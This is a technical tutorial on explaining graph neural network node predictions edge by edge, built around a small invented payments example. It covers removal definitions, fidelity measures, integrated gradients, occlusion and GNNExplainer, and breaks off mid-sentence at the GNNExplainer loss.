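# Explaining a graph neural network's node predictions edge by edge with surrogate models

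## What it means to explain a node's predicted class by its edges

A graph consists of nodes, which stand for things, and edges, which stand for links between them. In a payments graph, each node is a bank account, and an edge from A to T means that A sent money to T. Nodes usually also have features, such as an account's age or monthly turnover. Node classification means predicting a class for each node, such as "risky" or "ordinary", when only some nodes have known labels. A common test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents and 5,429 links in which every document belongs to one of seven classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their classifier on Cora with labels for only 20 documents per class.

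A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with messages from the node's neighbours, then predicts the node's class from the final vector. In a payment network, the prediction for an account depends on the account's own features, the features of accounts around it, and who has paid whom. An investigator who sees only "risky, 82%" cannot tell which payments mattered. Edge-level explanations try to show this by giving each edge a score for how much it raises or lowers the chosen output for the target node, the node whose prediction is being explained. Many methods fit a second, usually simpler model to the GNN's outputs, called a surrogate model, and obtain the scores by explaining that model instead of the GNN.

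### One layer of message passing

Nearly all GNNs repeat one operation with three steps. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put at least eight earlier models into this form, and Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, still organises the whole family around it. For a node v, the message step applies a function M to the current vector h(u) of each neighbour u; M may also take in v's own vector and any features of the edge. The aggregation step combines the messages arriving at v into a single vector. Neighbours have no particular order, so this step must give the same result in any order, which is why it is usually a sum, mean or maximum. The update step applies a function U to the combined vector and v's old vector to produce v's new vector. M and U hold the trained weights, which all nodes share.

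Each repetition is a layer. After the last layer, the network turns the target node's vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

For anyone scoring edges, the interesting part is how much weight a message carries on its way in. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write the layer so that this weight stands by itself, as a coefficient c(u,v):

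h′(v) = U( h(v), AGG over all edges u→v of c(u,v) · M(h(u), h(v)) )

Four common designs differ mainly in that coefficient.

| Design | Coefficient on the message from u to v |
|---|---|
| GIN (graph isomorphism network) | 1, so the layer adds up the messages at full strength |
| Mean aggregation | 1 / (number of v's neighbours) |
| GCN (graph convolutional network) | 1 / √(d(u)·d(v)), where d counts a node's links plus one for the node itself |
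| GAT (graph attention network) | a learned share, which depends on the features of both nodes |

In a GCN, a partner with many links counts for less. Suppose T has two links, so that d(T) = 3. A message from another account with two links gets the weight 1/3, while one from an account with 99 links gets 1/√300, or about 0.06. Kipf and Welling's rule thus depends on the sender's degree as well as the receiver's, so *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) is only roughly right to describe the GCN as a form of mean aggregation.

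The GAT in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) computes a score for each neighbour from the two nodes' features, then applies a softmax so that the scores are positive and add up to one over the neighbourhood. Bahi calls these attention shares unreliable for interpretability. One reason for caution in using them as explanations is that a share measures how strongly one layer weights a message, but not whether the message pushes the "risky" logit up or down.

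The choice of aggregation also limits what a network can distinguish. If four accounts send T the same message instead of two, the sum changes but the mean and maximum do not. Xu and colleagues designed GIN around the sum for this reason. In a mean-based network, another payer who resembles the existing ones may have no effect on T, and a correct explanation would have to show that.

### A constructed example

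The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A two-layer GNN flags account T as risky. There are three payments: A→T, B→T and C→A. Each edge has a switch g that equals 1 when the edge is present and 0 when it is absent, and the "risky" logit for T is

z = −0.5 + gAT(1 + 2·gCA) − gBT

The formula comes from a network with one feature per account: 1 for A, −1 for B and 2 for C. The first layer adds the numbers of an account's payers to its own number, so A goes from 1 to 3 and B stays at −1. The second layer sums the new numbers of T's payers and adds a constant of −0.5. On the intact graph, this gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The table lists all the other cases, with probabilities in brackets.

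| | B→T absent | B→T present |
|---|---|---|
| A→T absent (C→A present or not) | −0.5 (0.38) | −1.5 (0.18) |
| A→T present, C→A absent | 0.5 (0.62) | −0.5 (0.38) |
| A→T present, C→A present | 2.5 (0.92) | 1.5 (0.82) |

With the edges fixed, the model's logit is linear in the features apart from a constant, so raising C's feature by 1 raises the logit by 1, whatever the other features are. But the logit is not additive in the edges. C reaches T only through A, so the edge C→A adds 2 to the logit when A→T is present and nothing when A→T is absent. Three fixed numbers, one per edge, therefore can't reproduce the whole table.

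This also happens outside the invented example. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) points out that even a linear GNN can depend on its edge weights in a nonlinear way, because a path through two edges contributes the product of their weights. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024), which scores edges by running the network on many partial copies of the graph, uses the same dependence to avoid unnecessary runs. If the target node has no incoming edges in a copy, the edges further out cannot affect its output, which is already known. Skipping those copies cut the number of network runs by 20%.

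### Which edges can matter at all

A two-layer network passes information along at most two edges, so nothing more than two steps from the target node can affect its prediction. The nodes and edges whose messages can reach the target through the network's layers form the target's computation graph. An explainer only needs to score the edges in this graph.

An edge i→j matters for an L-layer network only if j lies within L − 1 steps of the target. For two layers, that leaves the edges ending at the target or at one of its direct neighbours. Early explainers drew the boundary too wide by including every edge among the nodes within two steps of the target. If the example also had a payment B→C, both B and C would lie within two steps of T, so these explainers would include the edge. But B's message would reach C in the first layer and A in the second, and it would need a third layer to reach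 T. With only two layers, T's logit stays at 1.5 with or without the new edge.

Akkas found that dropping the idle edges removed an average of 78 edges per explanation on Cora with a two-layer network. Each idle edge left in has to be scored, and a noisy method may give it a nonzero score even though it provably has no effect on the prediction.

Edges pointing away from the target can also affect its prediction. In an undirected graph, each link works as two directed edges, so T's message can travel to A in the first layer and return in the second. One link may then receive two scores, one per direction. He and Mishne draw the computation graph in layers, with a separate copy of an edge for each layer in which it carries a message. Some methods score every copy, but a single score per edge is more common and easier to give to an investigator.

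### What an explainer returns

A post-hoc explainer explains a trained network's predictions without changing the network. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) contrast this with self-interpretable networks, which have a module that selects a subgraph and predict from that subgraph alone. They note that post-hoc methods may pick out features that merely correlate with the task, and that making a network self-interpretable often reduces its accuracy.

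An edge score is always defined for a particular target node and class. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) includes both in its notation and allows the class to be either the predicted one or the true one. This choice can reverse the sign of an edge's score. For example, if the network wrongly classifies an honest account as risky, an edge that supports the "risky" prediction counts against the true class.

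Some scores have no sign. *GNNExplainer* (2019) searches for a small subgraph and a few node features that preserve the prediction. In practice it returns a mask, giving each edge a value for how strongly to keep it. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) observes that such a mask leaves it unclear whether an edge pushed the prediction up or down. This is a serious omission for an investigator who wants to know which edges counted against an account. In the running example, B→T lowers the logit by 1, so it is evidence in T's favour. A signed method can report this, but a mask that keeps only edges supporting the predicted class would put B→T at the bottom, next to edges that have no effect.

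Explanations can score units other than edges, and *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by the unit they score. In the running example, a node explanation could identify account A, but would not distinguish the money A received from C from the money A sent to T. A feature explanation could identify turnover as important, but would leave out the payments. A subgraph explanation could return C→A and A→T together, which reflects that the first edge works only through the second, but it would not rank them. Edge scores provide a ranking, but they require a rule for splitting a joint effect between two edges. Methods differ in how they split the 2 points that need both C→A and A→T.

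### Why anyone fits a surrogate

One can score edges directly on the graph neural network, by taking gradients or by switching edges off. Using a surrogate instead needs a justification because it adds a source of error. The scores may describe the surrogate well but the network badly.

Often the reason is access. A bank that buys risk scores from a vendor may be able to submit graphs and receive probabilities without ever seeing the weights. Kakkad and colleagues class all surrogate methods as black-box methods, since they build their training data from the network's inputs and outputs and need nothing else. (Yuan and colleagues also put GNNExplainer on their black-box list, which seems generous. It learns its mask by gradient descent through the network, and a service that returns only probabilities would not support that.)

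Surrogates can also reduce the computation needed for some kinds of score. The Shapley value of an edge is its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of adding the edges. Computing it exactly for one of n edges requires comparing the output with and without that edge for all 2^(n−1) subsets of the others, which is about 537 million subsets for 30 edges. A linear surrogate can estimate the same values from a sample, and Akkas illustrates the sampling scheme with 25,000 partial graphs for 30 edges. Saving computation is a weaker reason to prefer a surrogate over gradients, which take a single backward pass where they are available.

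The last common reason for using a surrogate is readability. People can read a list of coefficients or a short decision tree, but not a GNN. Yuan and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that the network behaves more simply in the neighbourhood of one input than it does overall, so a simple model can match it there. That neighbourhood may have to be small, since in the running example an additive model cannot match the network on even three edges. Some surrogates are themselves GNNs, which gives up readability for a closer fit. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses a GNN surrogate for a different reason. Many explainers feed the network graphs with fractional edge weights, and the paper shows that a GCN trained on unweighted graphs can misclassify these reweighted graphs although it classifies the originals correctly. A surrogate that has learned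 to handle fractional weights can stand in for the GCN.

A local surrogate is one fitted around a single target node. In its simplest edge-based form, the recipe is to draw many edge masks m, each a list of zeros and ones saying which edges to keep, and to record the network's output f(m) for each. One then chooses, from some simple family, the model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ w(m) · [f(m) − g(m)]²

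The weights w(m) set how much each partial graph counts. A global surrogate instead learns from the network's predictions for all nodes, so one can use it to explain any of these predictions.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it matches an annotated answer or people's view of what the reason should be. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose investigators know that B is a fraudster. An explanation that names B→T as the main reason for flagging T would convince them, but it would be false, because in this network B→T lowers the risk score. The network may be at fault, but an explanation that hides the fault doesn't help anyone find it. Yuan and colleagues want explanations to identify what is "important for the model, not our humans".

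Researchers measure plausibility on graphs built to have a known explanation. In the synthetic dataset BA-Shapes, five-node "house" shapes are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and a node's class depends on its place in a house. Researchers treat the edges of the house as the correct explanation. This is valid only to the extent that the trained network has learned to use the houses in its predictions, which high accuracy alone does not prove.

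Faithfulness needs no planted answer, only the network. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes the usual test as a check that the explanation contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction. Two measures cover the two halves. Let c be the class that the network predicts on the intact graph G, let f be its output for that class, and let S be the set of top-scored edges. For one target node,

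fidelity+ = f(G) − f(G without S)

fidelity− = f(G) − f(S alone)

and one averages each over many target nodes. A high fidelity+ means that the prediction needed these edges. A fidelity− near zero means that they are enough to sustain it. The class c stays fixed throughout, even if the prediction flips once edges are gone. The output f can be a logit or a probability, and there is also a coarser version that only counts whether the predicted class changes.

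Suppose S is the single edge A→T. Removing it lowers the logit from 1.5 to −1.5, so fidelity+ is 3. Keeping only A→T gives a logit of 0.5, so fidelity− is 1. The coarser version shows no loss here, since a logit of 0.5 still means "risky". Now suppose S also contains C→A. Fidelity+ is still 3, because C→A has no effect once A→T is gone, so fidelity+ does not show whether C→A belongs in the explanation. Fidelity− does show a difference. With only these two edges the logit is 2.5, and fidelity− drops to −1. It is negative because the omitted edge, B→T, lowers the logit. Negative values also occur in real tests. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the subgraph method SubgraphX reached −0.11, measured in probability, on a dataset of graphs built from tweets.

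The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. Di Mauro and colleagues use necessity and sufficiency, while *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses Fid+ for keeping the important part and Fid− for removing it, the reverse of the definitions above, although its introductory sentence describes Fidelity+ as removal. It is therefore worth looking up the formulas before comparing two published numbers. Even when the formulas match, "without S" can mean either deleting an edge and recomputing everything that depends on it, or only dropping its message. Both give the same logit in the running example, where every coefficient is 1.

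## Deciding what "removing an edge" means and which output to read

An edge score compares the network's output with an edge to its output without that edge. To compute one, we first have to decide what "without" means and which number to use as the output. The first decision made no difference in the running example, but a small change to the example makes it matter.

Suppose T averages the numbers from its payers instead of adding them, and everything else stays the same. A still contributes 3 and B contributes −1, so the mean is 1 and the logit is 0.5. Removing B→T can then mean two things. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edge set. T then has one payer, so the mean is 3 and the logit rises to 2.5. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero but leaves degrees, attention and other coefficients unchanged. The mean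 is still taken over two payers, one contributing 0, so it is 1.5 and the logit is 1.0.

| Edge removed | Logit after structural deletion | Logit after message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A→T | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| B→T | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C→A | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Deleting either A→T or B→T moves the logit by 2, in opposite directions, so the two edges matter equally by this measure. Suppressing A→T moves the logit by 1.5, but suppressing B→T moves it by only 0.5, which ranks B→T behind C→A. Both calculations are right, but deletion also changes the weight of the remaining message. When deleting B→T adds 2 points, 0.5 comes from losing B's message and 1.5 comes from A's message, whose weight rises from a half to one.

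The choice depends on the question. Deletion is the natural reading if an investigator asks what T's score would have been had B never paid T. Suppression fits the narrower question of how much B's message contributed, given that T has two payers.

### When the two removals agree

According to Di Mauro and colleagues, deletion and suppression give exactly the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the prediction depends only on the nodes' final vectors. First, the aggregator must absorb zeros, meaning that an extra zero message never changes its result. Second, the coefficients must be "edge-set free", meaning that removing some edges doesn't change the coefficient c(u,v) on any other edge. The result holds for any weights and any set of removed edges.

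The proof is by induction on the layers. Neither deletion nor suppression changes the node features, so the node vectors are the same in both cases before the first layer. Suppose they are the same before a given layer. The message function then produces the same message on each remaining edge. Under deletion, a node combines these messages using recomputed coefficients, which equal the old ones by the second condition. Under suppression, it combines the same messages using the old coefficients, plus some zeros, which, by the first condition, don't change the result. The combined vectors are therefore equal, and so are the updated vectors that enter the next layer.

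GIN meets both conditions, since it takes a plain sum and all its coefficients are 1. A GCN also takes a sum, but its coefficients depend on degrees. In the earlier case of a T with two links, a message from another two-link account had the weight 1/3. Delete T's other link and d(T) falls from 3 to 2, which raises that weight to 1/√6, or about 0.41. GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network, fails on the same condition, because the attention shares of the remaining neighbours grow until they again add up to one. Mean aggregation fails on the first condition, since a zero message still counts in the denominator. (One can also write a mean as a sum with coefficients of 1/n. In that form the second condition fails instead, and the outputs are the same.)

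When the aggregator is a sum, the gap between the two removals at a node's first layer has a simple form:

gap at v = Σ over remaining edges u→v of [c_new(u,v) − c_old(u,v)] · M(h(u), h(v))

The removed edges drop out of the formula. In the running example, both ways of removing B→T give the same first-layer result, so the formula also applies at T in the second layer. The only remaining edge is A→T, which gives (1 − 1/2) · 3 = 1.5, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0. A larger change in the coefficients need not mean a larger difference, since the reweighted messages can cancel.

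As a check, Di Mauro and colleagues ran both removals on untrained networks, for every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph. The largest difference in the logit was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, which can use either a mean or a sum, it was 0.410 with the mean and 0 with the sum, using the same weights. These results prove that a gap can arise, but we can infer little from them about its size in a trained network. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. In a mean layer whose coefficients equal the number of incoming edges, both conditions fail but the failures cancel, though nobody is likely to build such a layer.

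### Replacing a message with something other than zero

Setting a dropped message to zero is only one way to replace it. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, use a learned vector for each layer instead. They point out that a GNN trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable on nodes with few. Many edges in such a graph could carry nothing useful and still matter for normalisation. Replacing their messages with the learned vector removes the content but keeps the edges in place.

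Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, have a different objection to zeros. Suppression shrinks the average size of the messages in a layer, and the shrinkage accumulates over layers. Part of the change in the output may then come from the smaller scale and not from the missing information. Their replacement is a random vector ε of the same length as the original message m. An edge kept at strength ρ, between 0 and 1, carries

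√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

and the square roots keep the expected squared length equal to that of m. In the running example each message is a single number, so the replacement for B's −1 is −1 or +1 with equal probability. With the mean at T, the logit is then 0.5 or 1.5. The average is 1.0, the same as under suppression, because T's logit is linear in the messages it receives. In a network with nonlinear steps the two would generally differ, and one would need many random draws to get a stable score. Luo and colleagues work only on the classification of whole graphs.

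### Integrated gradients over edge switches

Edge removal has to be defined twice, once when an explainer computes its scores and again when someone tests those scores by removing edges. To see whether the two choices interact, Di Mauro and colleagues needed a scoring method that works with either definition. They used integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for inputs such as the pixels of an image. The method starts from a baseline input that represents absence, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradient along the way.

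For edges, the inputs are the switches g, which may now take any value from 0 to 1. The baseline has every switch at 0 and the intact graph has every switch at 1. The score of edge e is

IG(e) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂g(e) dα, with all switches set to α

The scores of all edges add up to f(all on) − f(all off), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In the original example, where T takes a sum, the gradient for A→T is 1 + 2α, which averages 2 over the path. The gradient for C→A is 2α, which averages 1, and the gradient for B→T stays at −1. The three scores add up to 2, the difference between the model's output on the empty graph (−0.5) and on the intact graph (1.5). The 2 points that need both C→A and A→T are split equally between those two edges. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself,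 but the output for an account with no payments may not be close to zero.

The switch can act in two places. It can multiply the message after the network has computed the coefficient, which gives a path of gradual message suppression. It can also enter the edge weights before degree normalisation or the attention softmax, which gives a path of gradual deletion. Both paths end at the same intact graph, but the gradients along them differ, so the rankings may too. (With the mean at T, only the message path works. On the other one the weights in the denominator vanish as the switches approach 0, and the gradients for A→T and B→T grow so fast that their integrals have no finite value. A GCN avoids this because each node also counts itself.)

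In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. On graphs, Di Mauro and colleagues needed 100 to 6,400 to keep the error in the total below 5%.

### Crossing the two removals

For each prediction, Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking with deletion switches and one with message switches, then tested both rankings under both kinds of removal. In each test, they removed the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. They recorded the fall in the logit of the originally predicted class and took the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the logit fell further or sooner.

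The experiment used nine datasets of whole graphs, four synthetic and five real, mostly of molecules. Pairing them with GIN, GCN and GATv2 gave 22 dataset-model combinations. Each combination had 40 trained networks, from ten random seeds at each of four depths, and up to 50 test graphs were explained for each network.

The nine GIN combinations served as controls, because deletion and suppression should in theory give the same result for GIN. The largest measured difference was below 0.00001 on the logit, which is rounding error. Two other combinations were excluded because their networks, trained on the toxicity dataset Tox21, did barely better than guessing. This left eight combinations with a GCN and three with GATv2.

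For these 11 combinations, the main quantity was an interaction, defined as the deletion ranking's advantage over the message ranking when the test deletes edges, minus its advantage when the test suppresses messages. It was positive in 10 of the 11, and in each of those 10 it was positive for all ten seeds. The interaction can be positive even if one ranking doesn't win its own test. The stronger outcome, in which each ranking wins its own test, occurred in nine combinations, and the paper calls it matched superiority. The table gives four of the 11 combinations.

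| Dataset and model | Deletion ranking's lead when the test deletes | Message ranking's lead when the test suppresses | Interaction (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist the interaction is positive, but the message ranking has the larger area even when the test deletes edges, so it is not true that each ranking does better on its matching test. BA-2Motifs is the exception among the 11 datasets, because its interaction was +0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four, and the 95% interval around the average includes zero.

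A fidelity comparison can therefore favour an explainer merely because it removes edges the same way the test does. It is easy to use different removals in the explainer and the test by accident. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, the GNNExplainer mask multiplies messages after normalisation, whereas a test that drops edges from the edge list removes them before normalisation.

The result for GNNExplainer itself is weaker. With one mask at each of the two places, the mask matched to the test was superior in only four of the 11 combinations. Different random starts on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings, and a pilot run found no training length, up to 1,600 passes, at which the rankings reliably settled. In a simpler comparison that kept the library's ranking fixed and changed only the test, the area differed in seven of the 11 combinations, five times in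 one direction and twice in the other. There is thus fair evidence that how the test removes edges affects GNNExplainer's measured fidelity, but much less evidence that building the mask to match the test helps.

All 22 combinations classify whole graphs rather than individual nodes, using a sum over the final vectors of all nodes. The theorem also applies to node classification, because a node's prediction also depends only on final vectors, but the sizes of the effects may differ. With a single target node, any reweighting of its incoming messages affects the output directly, instead of changing one term among many in a sum. That could make the gap larger, though nobody has shown this here. The three GATv2 combinations also all use molecular graphs, so they provide little evidence about attention networks on payment graphs.

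### Logit, margin or probability

Suppose a network has one logit z(k) for each class k, and the explanation concerns class c. Three outputs are in common use:

- the logit, z(c)
- the margin, z(c) − log Σ e^z(k), with the sum over all classes other than c
- the probability, p(c) = e^z(c) / Σ e^z(k), with the sum over all classes

The margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of class c. For a two-class network with a single logit, such as the one in the running example, the margin is the logit itself.

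Probabilities and logits can rank edges differently even there. With the mean at T, deleting A→T and deleting B→T each moved the logit by 2. In probability, deleting A→T lowered T's risk from 0.62 to 0.18, a change of 0.44, while deleting B→T raised it to 0.92, a change of 0.30. The changes differ because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1. Its slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 at a probability of 0.62 but only 0.001 at 0.999. For an account flagged with near certainty, every edge may get a gradient close to zero. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give this flattening as the main reason to prefer logits for some gradient methods.

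Logits have a different weakness when there are several of them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, yet can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. An edge that raises the "risky" and "ordinary" logits by 3 each would get a score of 3 on the "risky" logit without affecting the prediction. Two networks that always return the same probabilities could therefore have different logit explanations. For tests that perturb the input, they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy. Lerma and Lucas also favour probabilities in general, and specifically for integrated gradients, which uses gradients from the whole path and so is less affected if the probability flattens out at the end.

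Both papers study image classifiers, but the same algebra applies to graphs. The margin avoids both problems because a shift common to all logits cancels and the log-odds do not flatten. It therefore looks like the better default for a network with two or more logits, with probabilities reported alongside for readers who think in percentages.

According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities narrows as the number of classes grows, but fraud detection usually has only two. Di Mauro and colleagues read all three outputs from the same altered graphs and found a positive interaction in ten combinations on the logit, nine on the margin and ten on the probability. The logit and probability results did not cover exactly the same combinations. BA-2Motifs with a GCN showed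 the interaction only on the probability, and SPMotif with a GCN showed it only on the logit.

### The class and the direction of the edge

PyTorch Geometric has a setting for whether to explain the class the network predicted ("model") or the true class ("phenomenon"). An investigator looking at a newly flagged account does not yet know the true class and can only use the predicted one, while a developer reviewing past errors may want the true one.

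When a network treats each link as two directed edges, removing only one still lets information flow in the other direction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021), which explains a prediction by deleting edges, fills its mask symmetrically for undirected graphs so that both directions are removed together. Payments have a direction, but developers often add reverse edges so that information can also pass from receiver to payer, so if the question is about the payment, both edges should be removed.

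Integrated gradients makes the conversion simple, because you can add the scores of the two directions and the total still matches the change in output. Scores from single removals do not add up this way. In the original example, removing A→T alone lowers the output by 3 and removing C→A alone lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by only 3.

Some results in the crossed experiment changed when Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed whole links. Both the positive interaction and matched superiority then appeared in all 11 combinations. The result for BA-2Motifs with a GCN went from an unclear −0.263 to a clearly positive 0.332.

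### Removing an edge before or after training

Every removal so far happens after training: the graph changes and the network's weights stay put. One can also ask how the prediction would differ if the edge had been absent during training. Let θ be the weights trained on the full graph G, and θ′ the weights trained on G without edge e. For the target's output f,

f(θ, G) − f(θ′, G−e) = [f(θ, G) − f(θ, G−e)] + [f(θ, G−e) − f(θ′, G−e)]

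The first bracket is the effect of deleting the edge while keeping the network's weights fixed. The second is the effect of having learned different weights, and it can include edges outside T's computation graph. All nodes share the weights, so a payment between two labelled accounts far from T can change them, and therefore T's score, even though no message from that payment reaches T.

Retraining once per edge is slow, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, which use the gradient and curvature of the training loss to predict how the weights would move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, derived one for a simplified GCN without nonlinear steps. Removing an edge blocks its messages and raises the weights on the other edges at both of its ends, which changes the vectors of nearby training nodes. The method treats each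 changed node as an old training example taken out and a new one put in:

change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹ Σ [∇ℓ(new vector) − ∇ℓ(old vector)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one training node, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. On three citation networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing edges, nodes and training examples ranged from 0.847 to 0.981.

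Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, extended the idea to ordinary nonlinear GNNs and to added edges. They objected that earlier estimates covered only the change in weights. Their estimate also includes the effect of the altered message paths, so it approximates both brackets. On Cora, the two effects were of similar size but only weakly correlated, so at least on that graph, a score from a fixed network is a poor guide to what retraining would do.

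Heo and colleagues' estimates reached correlations of up to 0.95 with the measured effects, but they measured these effects by fine-tuning the original network under an objective that keeps it close to where it started, rather than by training a new one. They also measured properties of the whole graph, such as the validation loss, rather than the logit of one node.

"Influence" can refer to the effect of removal with or without retraining the network. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a node's influence as the change in a trained network's predictions when the node is removed from the graph, without retraining. An explanation of why a deployed network flagged T should also keep the network fixed, because that network produced the flag. Retraining is appropriate for other questions, such as whether a doubtful payment record should stay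 in the training data.

### What to write down

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Di Mauro and colleagues ask for any fidelity score to be reported with the removal, the output, the target class and the unit. The table below covers the choices above for edge scores on a single node, and its last column gives the entries for integrated gradients on the original example.

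| Choice | Options | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Network | fixed, or retrained without the edge | fixed |
| Output | logit, margin or probability | logit |
| Class | predicted or true | "risky", as predicted |
| Unit | one direction, or the whole link | one directed payment |
| Removal | deletion, suppression, or another replacement | deletion (suppression gives the same scores here) |
| Baseline and path | what counts as absence, and how to get there | no payments; all switches rise together |
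| Display | signed or absolute, rescaled or not | signed, not rescaled |

A method that samples randomly also needs its number of samples and its seed. With the entries above, the scores are 2 for A→T, 1 for C→A and −1 for B→T. If T takes a mean and edges are removed by message suppression, all three scores are half as large.

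## Scoring edges directly on the network: gradients, single removals and learned masks

Integrated gradients can take thousands of gradient calls for one explanation. Several other methods also score edges directly on the network, some with far less computation. A surrogate adds a source of error, so using one is justified only if it offers something these methods lack.

### Edge gradients

The cheapest score is the slope of the output with respect to an edge's switch, taken on the intact graph:

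gradient(e) = ∂f/∂g(e), with all switches at 1

One forward and one backward pass compute this slope for every edge at once. The user needs the network's weights or a service that returns gradients. In the running example, the scores are 3 for A→T, 2 for C→A and −1 for B→T.

A gradient measures how the prediction changes when an edge is weakened slightly, but an investigator usually wants to know the effect of removing the edge entirely. *GNNExplainer* rejects gradients because a graph's edges are either present or absent, and a gradient can be very large over a tiny interval between the two. Later comparisons have been more favorable. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang describe gradients as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more sophisticated methods.

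### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one edge and reads the change in the output:

occlusion(e) = f(G) − f(G without e)

Removing each edge in turn takes n + 1 runs of the network for n edges, so 31 runs for 30 edges. This method needs only the network's outputs, so a bank can apply it to a vendor's model if the vendor's service accepts edited graphs.

In the running example, occlusion gives 3, 2 and −1, the same as the gradient. They agree because the logit is a straight line in each switch when the other switches stay fixed, so the slope at 1 equals the whole drop from 1 to 0. They can differ in at least three situations:

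- The output is a probability. The gradients are then 0.45, 0.30 and −0.15, while occlusion gives 0.64, 0.44 and −0.11.
- A path uses the same edge twice. In a three-layer network with links in both directions, A's message can go to T, back to A and to T again. That path contributes the square of A→T's switch, so the gradient counts it twice and occlusion counts it once. (The mismatch disappears in a linear network if each layer's copy of the edge gets its own score.)
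- The network replaces negative numbers with 0, as many do. Suppose A's first-layer sum is −1, which becomes 0. Every payment into A then has a gradient of 0. If one of them contributed −4, removing it would raise A's number to 3, and only occlusion would detect this.

Some versions of occlusion discard the sign. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025), which uses a GNN to model human reasoning, runs the network ten times for each removed edge, averages the squared change in the output and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. In the running example, the squared changes of 9, 4 and 1 become 1, 0.375 and 0, so B→T would appear to have no effect.

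### Why the occlusion scores add up to too much

The three occlusion scores add up to 4, but removing all three payments lowers the logit by only 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. Multiplying out the formula for the logit shows where the extra 2 points come from:

z = −0.5 + gAT + 2·gAT·gCA − gBT

Removing either A→T or C→A eliminates the term 2·gAT·gCA, so occlusion credits its full 2 points to each edge. In general, occlusion counts a term that needs k edges k times in the total. Integrated gradients avoids this by giving each of the two edges 1 point.

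Each occlusion score still correctly measures how the prediction changes when that one edge is removed, but it is a mistake to read the scores as shares of the prediction.

Occlusion can also underestimate an edge's importance. Suppose T took the maximum of its payers' numbers, and two payers both sent a 3. Removing either edge alone would leave the maximum at 3, so both edges would score 0, even though removing both could change the prediction completely.

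### GNNExplainer's soft mask

Masks try to capture joint effects by changing many edges at once. *GNNExplainer* gives the example of an edge that matters only if another path exists to complete a cycle. The method looks for a small subgraph that leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the prediction. Since n edges have 2ⁿ subgraphs, it does not try them all, but gives each edge a weight ω between 0 and 1 and improves the weights step by step:

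1. Give each edge a random starting number M(e) and set its weight to ω(e) = 1/(1 + e^(−M(e))). The weights start at about a half on average.
2. Run the network with the weighted edges. (A GCN trained on unweighted graphs may misread these fractional weights.)
3. Compute the loss below, take its gradient, and adjust every M(e) to lower the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then drop the edges with low weights and keep the part still connected to the target node.

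For the class c being explained, the loss in common implementations is

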